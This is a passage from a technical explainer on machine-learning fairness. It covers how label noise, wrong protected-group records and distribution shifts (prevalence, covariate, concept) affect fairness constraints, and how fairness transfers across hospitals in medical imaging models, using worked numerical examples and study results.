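Suppose group A has 3,000 people and group B has 1,000. In each group, the best possible rule marks half of the people positive, and it is correct for 80% of the people it marks positive and 80% of the rest. Group B therefore has 500 truly positive people, and the rule marks 400 of them positive. Now suppose half of B's truly positive people are wrongly recorded as negative. Of the 500 people in B whom the rule marks positive, 200 now have positive records and 300 have negative ones. Ordinary training minimizes errors against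 the records, so it marks nobody in B positive, which is correct for only 50% of the group.

The constraint changes this result. Since all of B's recorded positives are truly positive, the measured TPR is correct, and the best rule has the same measured TPR in both groups. A model that marks nobody positive in B must now also mark nobody positive in A. That would remove 100 recorded errors in B but add 900 in A, so the algorithm keeps the best rule for both groups. Accuracy in B rises from 50% to 80%, and accuracy in A stays the same.

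The method works because A is large and has correct labels. Let $r$ be B's share of the population, $\eta$ the error rate of the best rule and $\nu$ the probability that a truly positive person in B has a negative record. The best rule beats marking nobody when

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\big] > 0.$$

The first term is the best rule's advantage in A. The second is its apparent advantage in B, which is negative when many labels are wrong. In the example, the terms are 0.45 and −0.05. If B makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the condition holds for every $\nu$ below one.

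The theorem also covers data from which some of B's records are missing at random, possibly at different rates for positives and negatives. But it does not hold for every fairness measure. Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong, because the best rule in the example has a measured false positive rate of 0.40 in B and 0.20 in A. Demographic parity fails when positive records are missing. If half of B's are missing, a perfect rule that marks half of each full group will mark only a third of the people remaining in B.

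A simpler remedy is to give B's positive records more weight until they make up the same share as in A. This works if the data have only wrong labels or only missing records, but it can fail if they have both. Suppose a quarter of B is truly positive, half of these people have negative records, and two thirds of B's truly negative people are missing from the data. A quarter of the remaining records are then labelled positive. If A's share is also a quarter, the weights do not change and the wrong labels are not corrected.

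Blum and Stangl describe their model as stylized and assume unlimited data. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended the result to any data distribution and any type of classifier, provided the most accurate classifier is already fair and meets a robustness requirement.

### Telling the two cases apart

The two papers don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions.

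- **Direction of the errors.** In Blum and Stangl's model, every positive record is correct. In the counterexamples, many truly negative people in B have positive records, and this distorts the measured TPR.
- **Equal prevalence.** Blum and Stangl assume that the best rule marks the same share of both groups and is equally accurate in both, so it has equal TPRs. If a rule that is 80% accurate in both groups marks half of A but only a quarter of B, its TPR is 0.80 in A and 0.57 in B. An equal opportunity constraint would then exclude the best rule even if every label were correct.
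- **Errors that strike positives at random.** Suppose B's 200 sick people include 100 with obvious tumours and 100 with faint ones. The model finds 95 of the obvious tumours and 65 of the faint ones, so its true TPR is 0.80. If doctors record all the obvious tumours and only 20 of the faint ones, the measured TPR will be about 0.90.
- **Separate rules.** Blum and Stangl let the model use group membership. Both counterexamples require one rule for everybody. If the model in the example of harm to A could use a separate rule for each group, it could mark everyone in B and classify A perfectly, and still meet the constraint.

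The dataset alone cannot show which case applies. In the hospital example, B has 280 people with positive records, and the model marks 168 of them. The same numbers would appear if 80 of the 280 were healthy people with the wrong label and the model were fair, or if all 280 were sick and the model missed 112 of them. In the second case, the constraint would be justified.

Someone therefore has to check true labels for a sample of people. If specialists re-examined 100 of the recorded positives in B, chosen at random, they would find about 29 healthy people in the first case and none in the second. With an estimate of $h$, the auditor can solve the formula for the true TPR:

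$$\frac{0.60 - 0.29 \times 0.10}{0.71} \approx 0.80.$$

Training algorithms can use similar corrections. Checking only recorded positives, though, would not reveal the missed faint tumours. To find those, doctors would need to test people with negative records and compare how often the model marks the newly found cases. This is more expensive, because if 80 of the 880 people recorded as healthy are sick, a hundred tests will find about nine of them.

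Knowing how the labels were produced also helps. Undertesting mostly mislabels positives as negatives, which fits Blum and Stangl's model if the missed patients resemble the diagnosed ones. The unemployment experiment in *Fault Lines*, which added false positive labels in one racial group, is closer to the counterexamples. If errors only mislabel negatives as positives, the measured FPR stays correct (see the table of measured rates), so constraining the FPR is safer than constraining the TPR.

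Equal prevalence is harder to check because doing so requires evidence from outside the dataset. Blum and Stangl point to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Surveys sometimes provide such evidence, but for many outcomes nobody has it.

### Wrong or missing group records

So far the hospital has known who belongs to A and who to B, but organisations often don't know this. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) list several reasons in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*. People may hide their religion or sexual orientation in surveys, census data go out of date, and developers may guess a person's race from a photograph or their social class from a postcode.

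Random errors in group records make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a model flags 30% of group A and 20% of group B, the groups are equally large, and one person in five is recorded in the wrong group. The measured rates are then 28% and 22%, so the gap appears to be 6 points instead of 10. With only two groups, developers can compensate by setting a tighter limit on the measured gap. This may not be enough if there are more groups or if the model uses the recorded group as an input.

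Wang and colleagues use total variation distance to compare the people who truly belong to a group with the people recorded as belonging to it. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If the distance for a group is at most $\gamma$, a model that meets a rate-based fairness criterion, such as demographic parity, on the recorded group misses it by at most $\gamma$ on the true group.

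This distance is usually impossible to measure directly, but if the errors leave a group's size unchanged, it is at most the share of the group's true members who are recorded in another group.

For example, suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 recorded members, and the model marks 240 in each group. Suppose also that 100 people who truly belong to A are recorded in B, and 100 who truly belong to B are recorded in A. In the worst case, the model marks all 100 of the misplaced A members and none of the misplaced B members. The true rates are then 34% in A and 14% in B. Each recorded rate of 24% is off by 10 points, as the bound allows, but the true gap between the groups is 20 points.

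Wang and colleagues used the bound to build a stricter constraint that allows for errors in the group records. The model must meet the fairness criterion on every distribution within distance $\gamma$ of the recorded group's distribution. If $\gamma$ is large enough, the true group's distribution is one of these, so the model must be fair to the true group too. This is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). It needs only an upper limit on the share of wrong records, but it protects against errors far worse than those that usually occur.

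Their other method needs a small extra dataset with both true and recorded groups. They use this dataset to estimate how likely a person in each recorded group is to belong to each true group. The model must then be fair under every assignment of people to groups that agrees with these estimates. The recorded groups can be of a different kind from the true ones. For example, country of residence could stand in for the language a person speaks at home.

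They tested both methods on the census income data and on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, with 10% to 50% of group records changed at random. Ordinary constrained training met the fairness criteria on the recorded groups, but its violations on the true groups grew with the noise. Its error rate stayed close to that of a model trained with correct groups, so accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On average, both robust methods met the criteria on the true groups at every noise level, but they made more errors, and DRO made the most.

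*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound and the DRO constraint to ranking. AUC compares people in pairs, so a comparison is unreliable if either person's group is recorded incorrectly. If 10% of group records are wrong at random, 19% of pairs include at least one incorrect record.

Researchers measured the largest gap between the AUC for any pair of groups and the overall AUC. On the census data with 10% of group records wrong, the gap was 0.079 without a fairness constraint, 0.035 with the better of two existing fair ranking methods and 0.033 with the new one. With 50% wrong, the gaps were 0.077, 0.037 and 0.032. The new method had the smallest gap in nearly every comparison, but often only by a little.

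The census data have two groups, men and women, so group records that are wrong at random 50% of the time contain no information about sex. Oddly, the existing methods still halved the gap at that error rate. That improvement must have come from something other than knowing who belonged to which group.

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, found that wrong records had a much stronger effect. Their method splits a neural network's internal description of each image into two parts. One part, trained to carry as little information about the protected attribute as possible, makes the prediction, and the other absorbs the rest. They tested it on celebrity photographs, predicting whether a person is labeled "attractive", with gender as the protected attribute. The table gives the gap in positive prediction rates between men and women, and average precision, which measures how well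 the model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

| Gender records in training | Demographic parity gap (points) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness training | 52.8 | 84.5 |
| All correct | 18.3 | 80.4 |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 | 82.8 |
| 30% wrong | 53.1 | 85.5 |
| 10% missing | 21.8 | 81.0 |
| 30% missing | 28.0 | 81.4 |
| 50% missing | 36.7 | 83.3 |
| 70% missing | 46.5 | 84.4 |

The method kept about 70% of its improvement when 10% of the records were wrong and none when 30% were wrong. Missing records did much less damage. Losing 30% of them reduced fairness about as much as getting 10% wrong.

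The size of the penalty may explain part of this. The method penalizes statistical dependence between the network's internal description and the recorded gender. For two groups with random errors at rate $q$, the measured dependence is multiplied by $(1-2q)^2$. This factor is 0.64 when 10% of records are wrong and 0.16 when 30% are, so the same penalty becomes much weaker. Shkabrii and colleagues kept all settings fixed in these runs, and a stronger penalty might recover some of the loss. When a gender record is missing, the method leaves that person out of the fairness penalty but still uses the image to learn the main task. On this dataset, an organisation unsure of someone's gender would have done better to leave the field blank than to guess and be wrong a third of the time.

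## Which fairness measures change when the population changes?

Wrong records can make a fair model look unfair even if the population never changes. Measured fairness can also change when every record is correct but the population changes after the test. If the hospital in the worked example keeps the same model and only its patients change, the effect depends on the kind of shift and on the fairness measure.

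| Measure | Prevalence shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Demographic shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | can change | can change | changes only if the mix of features changes too | stays the same |
| Equal opportunity, equalized odds | stay the same | can change | can change | stay the same |
| Predictive parity | can change | can change | can change | stays the same |
| Worst-group accuracy | can change | can change | can change | stays the same |

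Demographic shift has no effect because it changes only the sizes of the groups, and none of these measures depends on size.

### Prevalence shift

Suppose a prevalence shift doubles the number of sick people in group B, to 400 of its 1,000, and nothing changes in A. The TPR in B is

$$\text{TPR}_B = \sum_x P(\hat Y=1 \mid x, B)\; P(x \mid Y=1, B).$$

The first factor, the model's decision for a person with features $x$, is fixed. Prevalence shift doesn't change the second, which is how common those features are among sick people in B. The model therefore still marks 80% of the sick and, by the same argument, 10% of the healthy.

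| | A, and B before the shift | B after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive people | 200 | 400 |
| TPR and FPR | 0.80 and 0.10 | 0.80 and 0.10 |
| Positive prediction rate | 24% | 38% |
| Positive predictions that are correct | 67% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 86% |

Asiaee and Aryan prove in general that a model that meets equalized odds or equal opportunity before a prevalence shift still meets it afterwards. Chen, Raab and colleagues had already noted this for equalized odds in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022).

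Demographic parity fails because the positive prediction rate, $p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}$, rises with prevalence. Its slope is TPR minus FPR, here 0.70, so each extra point of prevalence in B adds 0.7 points to the gap. A rise of about seven points would use up a five-point tolerance. Chen and colleagues point out that the gap grows faster for a more accurate model, because its slope is steeper.

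Predictive parity changes because, by Bayes' rule, the share of marked people who are sick depends on prevalence. Before the shift, B had one sick person for every four healthy ones. The model is eight times as likely to mark a sick person as a healthy one, so it marked two sick people for each healthy one, and 67% of the people it marked were sick. After the shift, B has two sick people for every three healthy ones, so the model marks 16 sick people for every three healthy ones, and 84% of the people it marks are sick. For a rare disease, predictive parity can change a lot while demographic parity hardly changes. If prevalence rose from 1% to 2%, the positive prediction rate would go from 10.7% to 11.4%, but the share of marked people who are sick would nearly double, from 7.5% to 14%.

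More people in B are sick, so more of them get an appointment. The resulting 14-point gap in positive predictions does not mean the model now treats B worse. Whether the gap matters depends on why the hospital wanted demographic parity.

### When parity can survive

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful model cannot, in general, satisfy demographic parity both before and after a prevalence shift. Write $\Delta$ for TPR minus FPR in a group, and $p$ and $p'$ for its prevalence before and after. If the two groups have equal positive prediction rates in both periods, subtracting one equation from the other gives

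$$(p'_A - p_A)\,\Delta_A = (p'_B - p_B)\,\Delta_B.$$

The theorem allows two exceptions. Either the model is no better than chance in both groups, so that both values of $\Delta$ are zero, or the changes in prevalence satisfy

$$\frac{p'_A - p_A}{p'_B - p_B} = \frac{\Delta_B}{\Delta_A}.$$

The first equation also holds if only one group's prevalence changes and the model is at chance only in that group, a case the theorem leaves out. In the worked example, $\Delta$ is 0.70 in both groups, so parity would remain only if prevalence rose by the same number of percentage points in A as in B.

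A remark elsewhere in the paper gives a looser condition that doesn't match the theorem, which is that prevalence must change by the same proportion in every group. Suppose 20% of A are sick, and the model marks 24% of A as before. In B, 40% are sick, and the model finds 60% of them and never marks a healthy person, so it marks 24% of B too. If prevalence doubles in both groups, the model will mark 38% of A and 48% of B. With A's prevalence doubled, parity would hold only if B's rose to about 63%. Equal proportional changes preserve parity only when the two groups have the same FPR.

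Predictive parity still holds after the population changes if the odds of being positive change by the same factor in both groups. Asiaee and Aryan list a model with equal ratios of TPR to FPR as a special case, but equal ratios aren't enough. In the worked example, both groups have a ratio of eight and predictive parity fails.

### Resetting thresholds without new labels

An organisation that must satisfy demographic parity, perhaps for legal reasons, will have to adjust its model after a prevalence shift. Asiaee and Aryan propose a three-step method for this, TAP-GPPS, which uses the old labelled data and new records that contain features and group membership but no outcomes.

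1. **Estimate the new prevalence in each group.** The hospital knows the model's TPR and FPR and can count how many people in B the model now marks. If the share is 38%, the formula for the positive prediction rate gives a prevalence of $(0.38 - 0.10)/(0.80 - 0.10) = 0.40$.
2. **Correct the predicted probabilities.** The method multiplies each person's odds by the change in the group's odds. For B this factor is 8/3, so a patient whose old predicted risk was 50% now has a risk of 73%.
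3. **Choose thresholds.** For each candidate rate, say 25%, the method finds the threshold in each group at which the model marks that share of people. It then picks the rate with the lowest estimated error, which it computes from the old TPR and FPR and the new prevalences.

The formula in the first step goes back at least to 1966, according to *Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018). Asiaee and Aryan use a general version from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). They also try an older procedure that corrects everyone's probability using a guess at the prevalence, averages the results to get a better guess, and repeats until the estimate stabilizes. The two methods gave nearly identical results. The formula is sensitive to error when the model is weak, because it divides by TPR minus FPR. A one-point error in the counted share becomes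 a 1.4-point error in prevalence when that difference is 0.70, and a five-point error when it is 0.20.

The researchers first tested the method on artificial data in which one group's prevalence rose from 30% to 50% and the other's fell from 50% to 30%. The equalized odds gap in the table is the TPR gap plus the FPR gap.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equalized odds gap (points) |
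|---|---|---|---|
| Model left alone | 82.7% | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| New thresholds, probabilities not corrected | 81.0% | 2.3 | 14.9 |
| TAP-GPPS, repeated-averaging version | 81.0% | 2.0 | 15.2 |

Correcting the probabilities made almost no difference because the correction never changes the order of people within a group. Once the hospital has decided to mark 25% of each group, it will select the same people with or without the correction, which matters only for choosing the rate and estimating accuracy. Anyone who can count positive predictions by group can restore demographic parity without knowing the new prevalence. However, the new thresholds broke equalized odds, which had still held after the shift.

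The second test used the census income data, again with sex as the protected attribute.

| Prevalence in the two groups after the shift | Gap, model left alone (points) | Gap, TAP-GPPS (points) | Accuracy, model left alone | Accuracy, TAP-GPPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 14.9 | 0.4 | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| 15% and 40% | 18.9 | 1.3 | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| 8% and 45% | 21.6 | 0.6 | not reported | 80.6% |

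In the first row, a five-point difference in prevalence can explain at most five points of the gap. The other ten or so points must come from error rates that already differed between the sexes. Requiring demographic parity reduces accuracy more as the groups' prevalences move apart, since even a perfect model would mark very different shares of each group as positive.

These experiments confirm the algebra but do not test the assumption behind it. The researchers shifted the census data by resampling people within each combination of sex and income, so the features within each combination stayed the same by construction. They also describe tests on court records and a medical spending survey, where prevalence changes naturally from year to year, but report no results for either. The method requires knowing each person's group when the model is in use.

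### Covariate shift

Suppose the model in the worked example uses only one feature, whether a person has strong symptoms, and marks everyone who has them. In each group, 240 people have strong symptoms, and 160 of them (two in three) are sick. Of the other 760 people, 40 (one in 19) are sick. The model therefore has the usual TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.10.

Now suppose only 120 people in B have strong symptoms. Covariate shift leaves the risk for given features unchanged, so 80 of them are sick, along with about 46 of the other 880. The TPR in B falls to 80/126, or 0.63, because patients with weak symptoms, whom the model always misses, now make up more of the sick. The FPR falls to 0.05 and the positive prediction rate to 12%. Equal opportunity fails by 17 points, but predictive parity holds because two in three positive predictions are still correct, as in A. It holds only because everyone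 with a positive prediction has the same risk. If some people with strong symptoms had a 90% risk and others a 50% risk, a change in their proportions would break predictive parity too.

A shift like this, in which one group's features change and the other's do not, is called asymmetric covariate shift. The term comes from *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023), where the typical case is a training set that covers one group fully but only part of the other. An equal opportunity constraint on the old data would not help, since it was already satisfied there.

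Medical researchers call a related problem the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) simulated a disease such as diabetes, which a person has if their true blood sugar is above a threshold. The test measures blood sugar with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people close to the threshold. When prevalence was increased by raising the whole population's average blood sugar, both the TPR and the FPR rose, and each varied by about 30% over the simulated range.

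If diabetes becomes more common in B because everyone's blood sugar has risen, the sick people in B are sicker than before and the healthy ones are closer to being sick. Prevalence has changed, but this is not a prevalence shift as defined here, so equalized odds may not carry over.

Evidence from real tests is mixed. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant link between prevalence and a test's error rates. The FPR rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each point of prevalence. At that rate, the 20-point rise in B would take its FPR from 0.10 to between 0.12 and 0.20. Critics of a larger pooled analysis object that such studies combine different tests for different diseases (*Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence*, a letter to the medical journal CMAJ). Doctors need tests with very few false positives where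 a disease is rare, so the pattern may reflect which tests they use in each setting. But the critics accept that the mix of patients can affect the TPR. For example, a home pregnancy test works better the longer a woman has been pregnant.

### Concept shift

Suppose a new strain of the disease causes few symptoms. Group B still has 240 people with strong symptoms and 200 sick people, but now only 80 of the sick have strong symptoms. The model marks the same number of people as sick as before, so its log of predictions looks normal. But its TPR in B has halved to 0.40, its FPR has doubled to 0.20, and only a third of its positive predictions are correct.

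Demographic parity still holds at 24%, but nothing limits how much the other measures could worsen. The 240 people whom the model marks could include all 200 sick people or none of them, so the TPR could be anything from zero to one. If the symptoms of healthy people changed as well, demographic parity could also fail.

Developers sometimes respond to concept shift by removing the features whose meaning changes. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, show in a simulation that this can restore accuracy but make fairness worse. Their model predicts flu from age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Clinics differ in their patients' ages and in how accurately they measure temperature, since some rely on what patients report. A model trained on all three features at one clinic lost accuracy at other clinics as they grew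 more different from it. A model without temperature stayed accurate, because exposure and age relate to flu in the same way everywhere, but its error rates differed more between adults and children. Training this smaller model with an equalized odds constraint at the original clinic solved both problems. This works because, within each age group, nothing the smaller model uses changes between clinics. Developers have to know that in advance, and Singh and colleagues note that the problem has no general solution without such assumptions.

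### Biased labels and changing prevalence together

A hospital's training data may contain wrong labels, and prevalence may later change as well. *Label Bias, Label Shift* (Brown and Dai, 2020) tested this combination on artificial data and census data. In the artificial data, each person has a single score, averaging 5 for truly positive people and 2 for truly negative people, with a standard deviation of 1. The researchers recorded 5% to 25% of group B's true positives as negative and, in some versions, the same share of group A's true negatives as positive. They trained a logistic regression model and five fairness methods on versions in which both groups had the same true prevalence, then tested them on versions with other prevalences and label errors.

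Most of the methods were robust to label errors on most measures, with two exceptions when the errors ran in both directions. Calibrated Equalized Odds learned a substantially different rule from such data, and the type of noise mattered much more than the amount. With Reweighing, models that were fair on the true labels looked unfair when the test labels contained these errors. This fits the previous section's formula for measured TPR, since these errors include true negatives recorded as positives.

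The encouraging result depends on the task being easy. A threshold halfway between the two averages would classify about 93% of each class correctly, which leaves little room for wrong labels to move the threshold. The invariance theorem explains why error rates on the true labels held steady when prevalence changed, since the score distributions within the positive and negative classes stayed the same. Demographic parity would have failed if the groups' prevalences had moved apart. With a TPR of 0.93 and an FPR of 0.07, each ten points of difference in prevalence adds nearly nine points to the demographic parity gap.

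### Checking the assumption without new labels

The guarantee for equalized odds holds only if the model's inputs have the same distribution as before among sick people and among healthy people in each group. A hospital cannot confirm this from unlabelled records. In the covariate shift example, the model marked 12% of group B. If the hospital wrongly assumed a prevalence shift, it would calculate a prevalence of $(0.12 - 0.10)/0.70$, or about 3%. Covariate shift and prevalence shift both fit the unlabelled records exactly.

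| For 1,000 people in B | If it is a prevalence shift | If it is a covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Truly sick | 29 | 126 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Sick among the 120 people marked | 23 | 80 |

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of shift. In its example, no method is right under both covariate shift and prevalence shift.

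Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out the assumption. Under prevalence shift, the model's scores in the new population must be a mixture of the scores that positive and negative people had before. In the worked example, the model would have to mark between 10% and 80% of B, so a rate of 5% or 90% would show that something else had changed. *Quantification under prior probability shift* turns this into a statistical test that compares whole distributions of scores. Passing the test is only weak evidence for the assumption, though. If everyone in B, sick or healthy, had scores distributed like those of sick people before, the data would still fit a mixture, and the method would estimate that all of B was sick.

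Even when labels are available, real shifts rarely match one category exactly. Chen and colleagues examined US census records of about 1.6 million people and found that differences between states looked more like covariate shift, while changes within a state from 2014 to 2018 looked more like prevalence shift, though each assumption held at best approximately.

A few new labels can help distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift. In the example of the 12%, testing 20 of the people the model marked would probably find about four sick people under prevalence shift and 13 under covariate shift. Measuring the new TPR takes far more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, classifiers that return a list of plausible labels. It finds that the number of new labels needed for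 each class grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, so halving the error takes four times as many. The same relationship holds for sampling error in a TPR. To measure a TPR of about 0.80 to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 250 truly sick people from B. At a prevalence of 20%, it would have to establish the true condition of about 1,250 people to find them.

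## Do models that were fair in testing stay fair in new places and later years?

Models that were fair in testing sometimes stay fair, but fairness at one hospital or in one state is a poor guide to fairness in the next. In the largest medical study, models usually stayed accurate elsewhere but often did not stay fair. In census data, fairness seems to last better over a few years than from place to place.

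### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on one collection of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR, using six training methods with various settings. Each model had to recognise an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or an X-ray with nothing wrong. The researchers compared patients by age, sex, race, and sex and race together. They measured fairness as the gap between groups in the rate of mistakes that leave a sick person untreated. For the three diseases, that mistake is a missed case, so the gap equals the gap in true positive rate (TPR). For "nothing wrong", it is a false positive.

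Models trained on average loss had gaps in error rate of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. For enlarged hearts, the gap was about 20 points. Two methods, group DRO and DANN, closed this gap with little loss of AUC. Group DRO minimizes loss on the group where it is highest. DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the main network's internal representation of the image, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. However, among models that predict whether an image shows "nothing wrong", those with smaller error gaps tended to have larger differences between groups in how well predicted risks matched actual rates.

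The researchers then ran the models, without retraining, on five other X-ray collections from several countries. For each of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient grouping, they checked whether the models that were fairest on the original data were also the fairest on the new data. For fluid around the lungs, compared by age, the correlation between the fairness gaps on the original and new data was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, compared by sex and race together, it was −0.50, so the models that looked fairer in testing tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three more were positive but below 0.5. Even where the correlation was high, the gaps could have been larger at the new hospitals, because a high correlation means only that the ranking of models carried over.

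A model can also become unfair by getting worse for everyone at different speeds. Yang and colleagues split the gap at a new site into three parts:

$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} + \text{rise in group 1's error rate} - \text{rise in group 2's error rate}.$$

One model learned from CheXpert, another of the collections, to recognise X-rays with nothing wrong. On CheXpert, it wrongly cleared sick women at a rate only 0.1 percentage points higher than sick men. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew to $0.1 + 3.9 - 0.8 = 3.2$ points, which a fairness constraint at the first site could not have prevented.

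The study also covered photographs of skin and of the back of the eye, but only at the training site. In the eye data, the share of retinal disease cases missed differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 60 to 80 and those aged 18 to 40. In the skin data, the gaps were under two points. The evidence on transfer comes only from chest X-rays, and for race it comes from only two collections because the other four did not record race.

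### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that helps a model predict the label in its training data but has no medical connection to the disease. Earlier studies found that networks can identify a patient's race, sex and age from an X-ray far better than radiologists can, and that some predict disease using signs of which hospital took the image.

Yang and colleagues measured how much information about a patient's group a model had picked up by training a simple classifier to guess the group from the model's frozen internal description of each image. The better the guesses, the larger the fairness gap tended to be. The correlation was 0.82 for gaps between age groups in predicting "nothing wrong" and 0.59 for gaps between sexes in predicting a collapsed lung. This does not prove that the group information caused the gaps, since a network can contain information that it does not use for its predictions.

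Shortcuts make transfer hard to predict. Suppose doctors use a portable machine to scan the most seriously ill patients in bed, and a model learns to treat the look of these scans as a sign of disease. It detects every sick patient scanned this way but only half of the other sick patients. Its TPR then depends on which sick patients get portable scans.

| Hospital | Sick patients scanned with the portable machine, A and B | TPR, A and B |
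|---|---|---|
| Where the developers tested the model | 60% and 60% | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| Second hospital | 80% and 20% | 0.90 and 0.60 |
| Third hospital | 20% and 80% | 0.60 and 0.90 |

The disease and the model are the same in all three hospitals. Nothing in the first hospital's data indicates the 30-point gap at the second or its reversal at the third. Equalized odds still holds after a prevalence shift, but a change in which patients get which scanner is a different kind of shift.

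Similar problems occur in models that diagnose cancer from slides of tissue. A study in *Cell Reports Medicine* in December 2025 tested four of these models on slides from many institutions, covering 20 types of cancer. Accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks, according to Harvard Medical School's account of the study (Caruso, *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*). For example, the models had trouble telling apart subtypes of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and subtypes of breast cancer in younger patients.

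The researchers offered three explanations. Some groups supplied fewer training slides. Some cancers are rarer in certain groups, so the models had less practice recognising them there, even when the number of slides was similar. The models also seemed to use traces of genetic mutations as a stand-in for the type of cancer, which fails in groups where those mutations are less common. These traces have a biological basis, unlike signs that a portable scanner was used, but they are no more reliable when a model is applied to new groups.

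Their remedy, FAIR-Path, trains the network to exaggerate differences between cancer types and play down differences between demographic groups. It reduced the disparities by about 88%, but Caruso gives no separate figure for hospitals outside the training data. Tsai (2026), a co-author of the study, used the same kind of training in a doctoral thesis, *A Framework for Trustworthy Multi-Task Prediction and Fairness Inference*. That method removed about 74% of the statistically significant gaps in the training datasets and 44% in outside ones. The two percentages are not perfectly comparable, because a gap can stop being significant without shrinking much, especially in a small dataset. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* describes a study in which larger general-purpose models narrowed the gaps without closing them, though the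 study included few patients from some groups.

Developers rarely test for these failures. The review *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) covers 78 studies of models that classify images from pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested their models on data from another centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven compared accuracy across groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points.

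### Does it help to remove group information?

Yang and colleagues looked for a way to choose a model that would stay fair elsewhere, using only data from the training site. They discarded every model whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model, then compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and patient grouping. Choosing the model whose internal representations contained the least information about the patient's group gave smaller fairness gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in testing. Among training methods, DANN did best.

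The reported p-value for the comparison of selection rules is about $10^{-93}$. A rank test on 42 settings cannot produce a number that small, so it probably comes from the 1,000 random resamples the researchers drew from their results. It is little help in predicting how well the rule would work on a sixth outside dataset.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness*, dispute the general advice to remove group information from a network's internal representation. If that representation has the same distribution in every group, so do the model's predictions, a property called demographic parity. When a disease is more common in one group, a model with this property must make mistakes. Suppose 20% of group A and 40% of group B are sick, and the model marks the same share $s$ of each group as sick. Its error rate is at least $|0.20 - s|$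 in A and $|0.40 - s|$ in B, so the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points whatever $s$ is.

The alternative is to match the groups separately among sick people and among healthy people. This gives equalized odds, which still holds when prevalence shifts, for the reason given in the previous section. The researchers compared both approaches with ordinary training on several datasets.

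| Data | Training | AUC | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equalized odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | Ordinary | 0.89 | 40 | 28 |
| | Groups matched overall | 0.79 | 4 | 40 |
| | Groups matched within each outcome | 0.86 | 17 | 8 |
| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.90 | 30 | 5 |
| | Groups matched overall | 0.71 | 1 | 31 |
| | Groups matched within each outcome | 0.89 | 27 | 3 |
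| Communities and Crime (US) | Ordinary | 0.85 | 43 | 20 |
| | Groups matched overall | 0.67 | 5 | 28 |
| | Groups matched within each outcome | 0.85 | 40 | 28 |

Matching the groups overall made equalized odds worse on all three datasets and greatly reduced accuracy. Matching within each outcome helped on the two census datasets but not on the third. It also has a weakness when sick patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, because the network must then represent mild and severe cases as though they were alike.

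These results are compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods do not remove group information completely, and they suspect that this explains the benefits reported in earlier studies. DANN may have weakened the shortcuts in the X-ray models while keeping useful information, and the cut-off on AUC would have excluded models that lost too much of it. Yang and colleagues also accept that a model should use group membership where it is a real cause of disease, as sex is for breast cancer. So there is some support for preferring, among equally accurate models, one that encodes less about the patient's group, but much less support for removing that information regardless of the effect on accuracy.

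### Finding out which part of the data changed

A hospital whose model has become unfair needs to know what changed before it can choose a remedy. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) developed statistical tests to identify such changes in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. One of their models sorts photographs of skin conditions into 26 common conditions and an "other" category. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service with 17 sites in two US states, and counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new cases from the same service and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

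The researchers assumed a causal order in which age and sex affect which skin condition a person has, and all three affect what the photographs look like. They then asked whether country directly affected each part of the data after accounting for everything earlier in that order. This adjustment matters because a condition could be more common in Colombia simply because the patients there are older.

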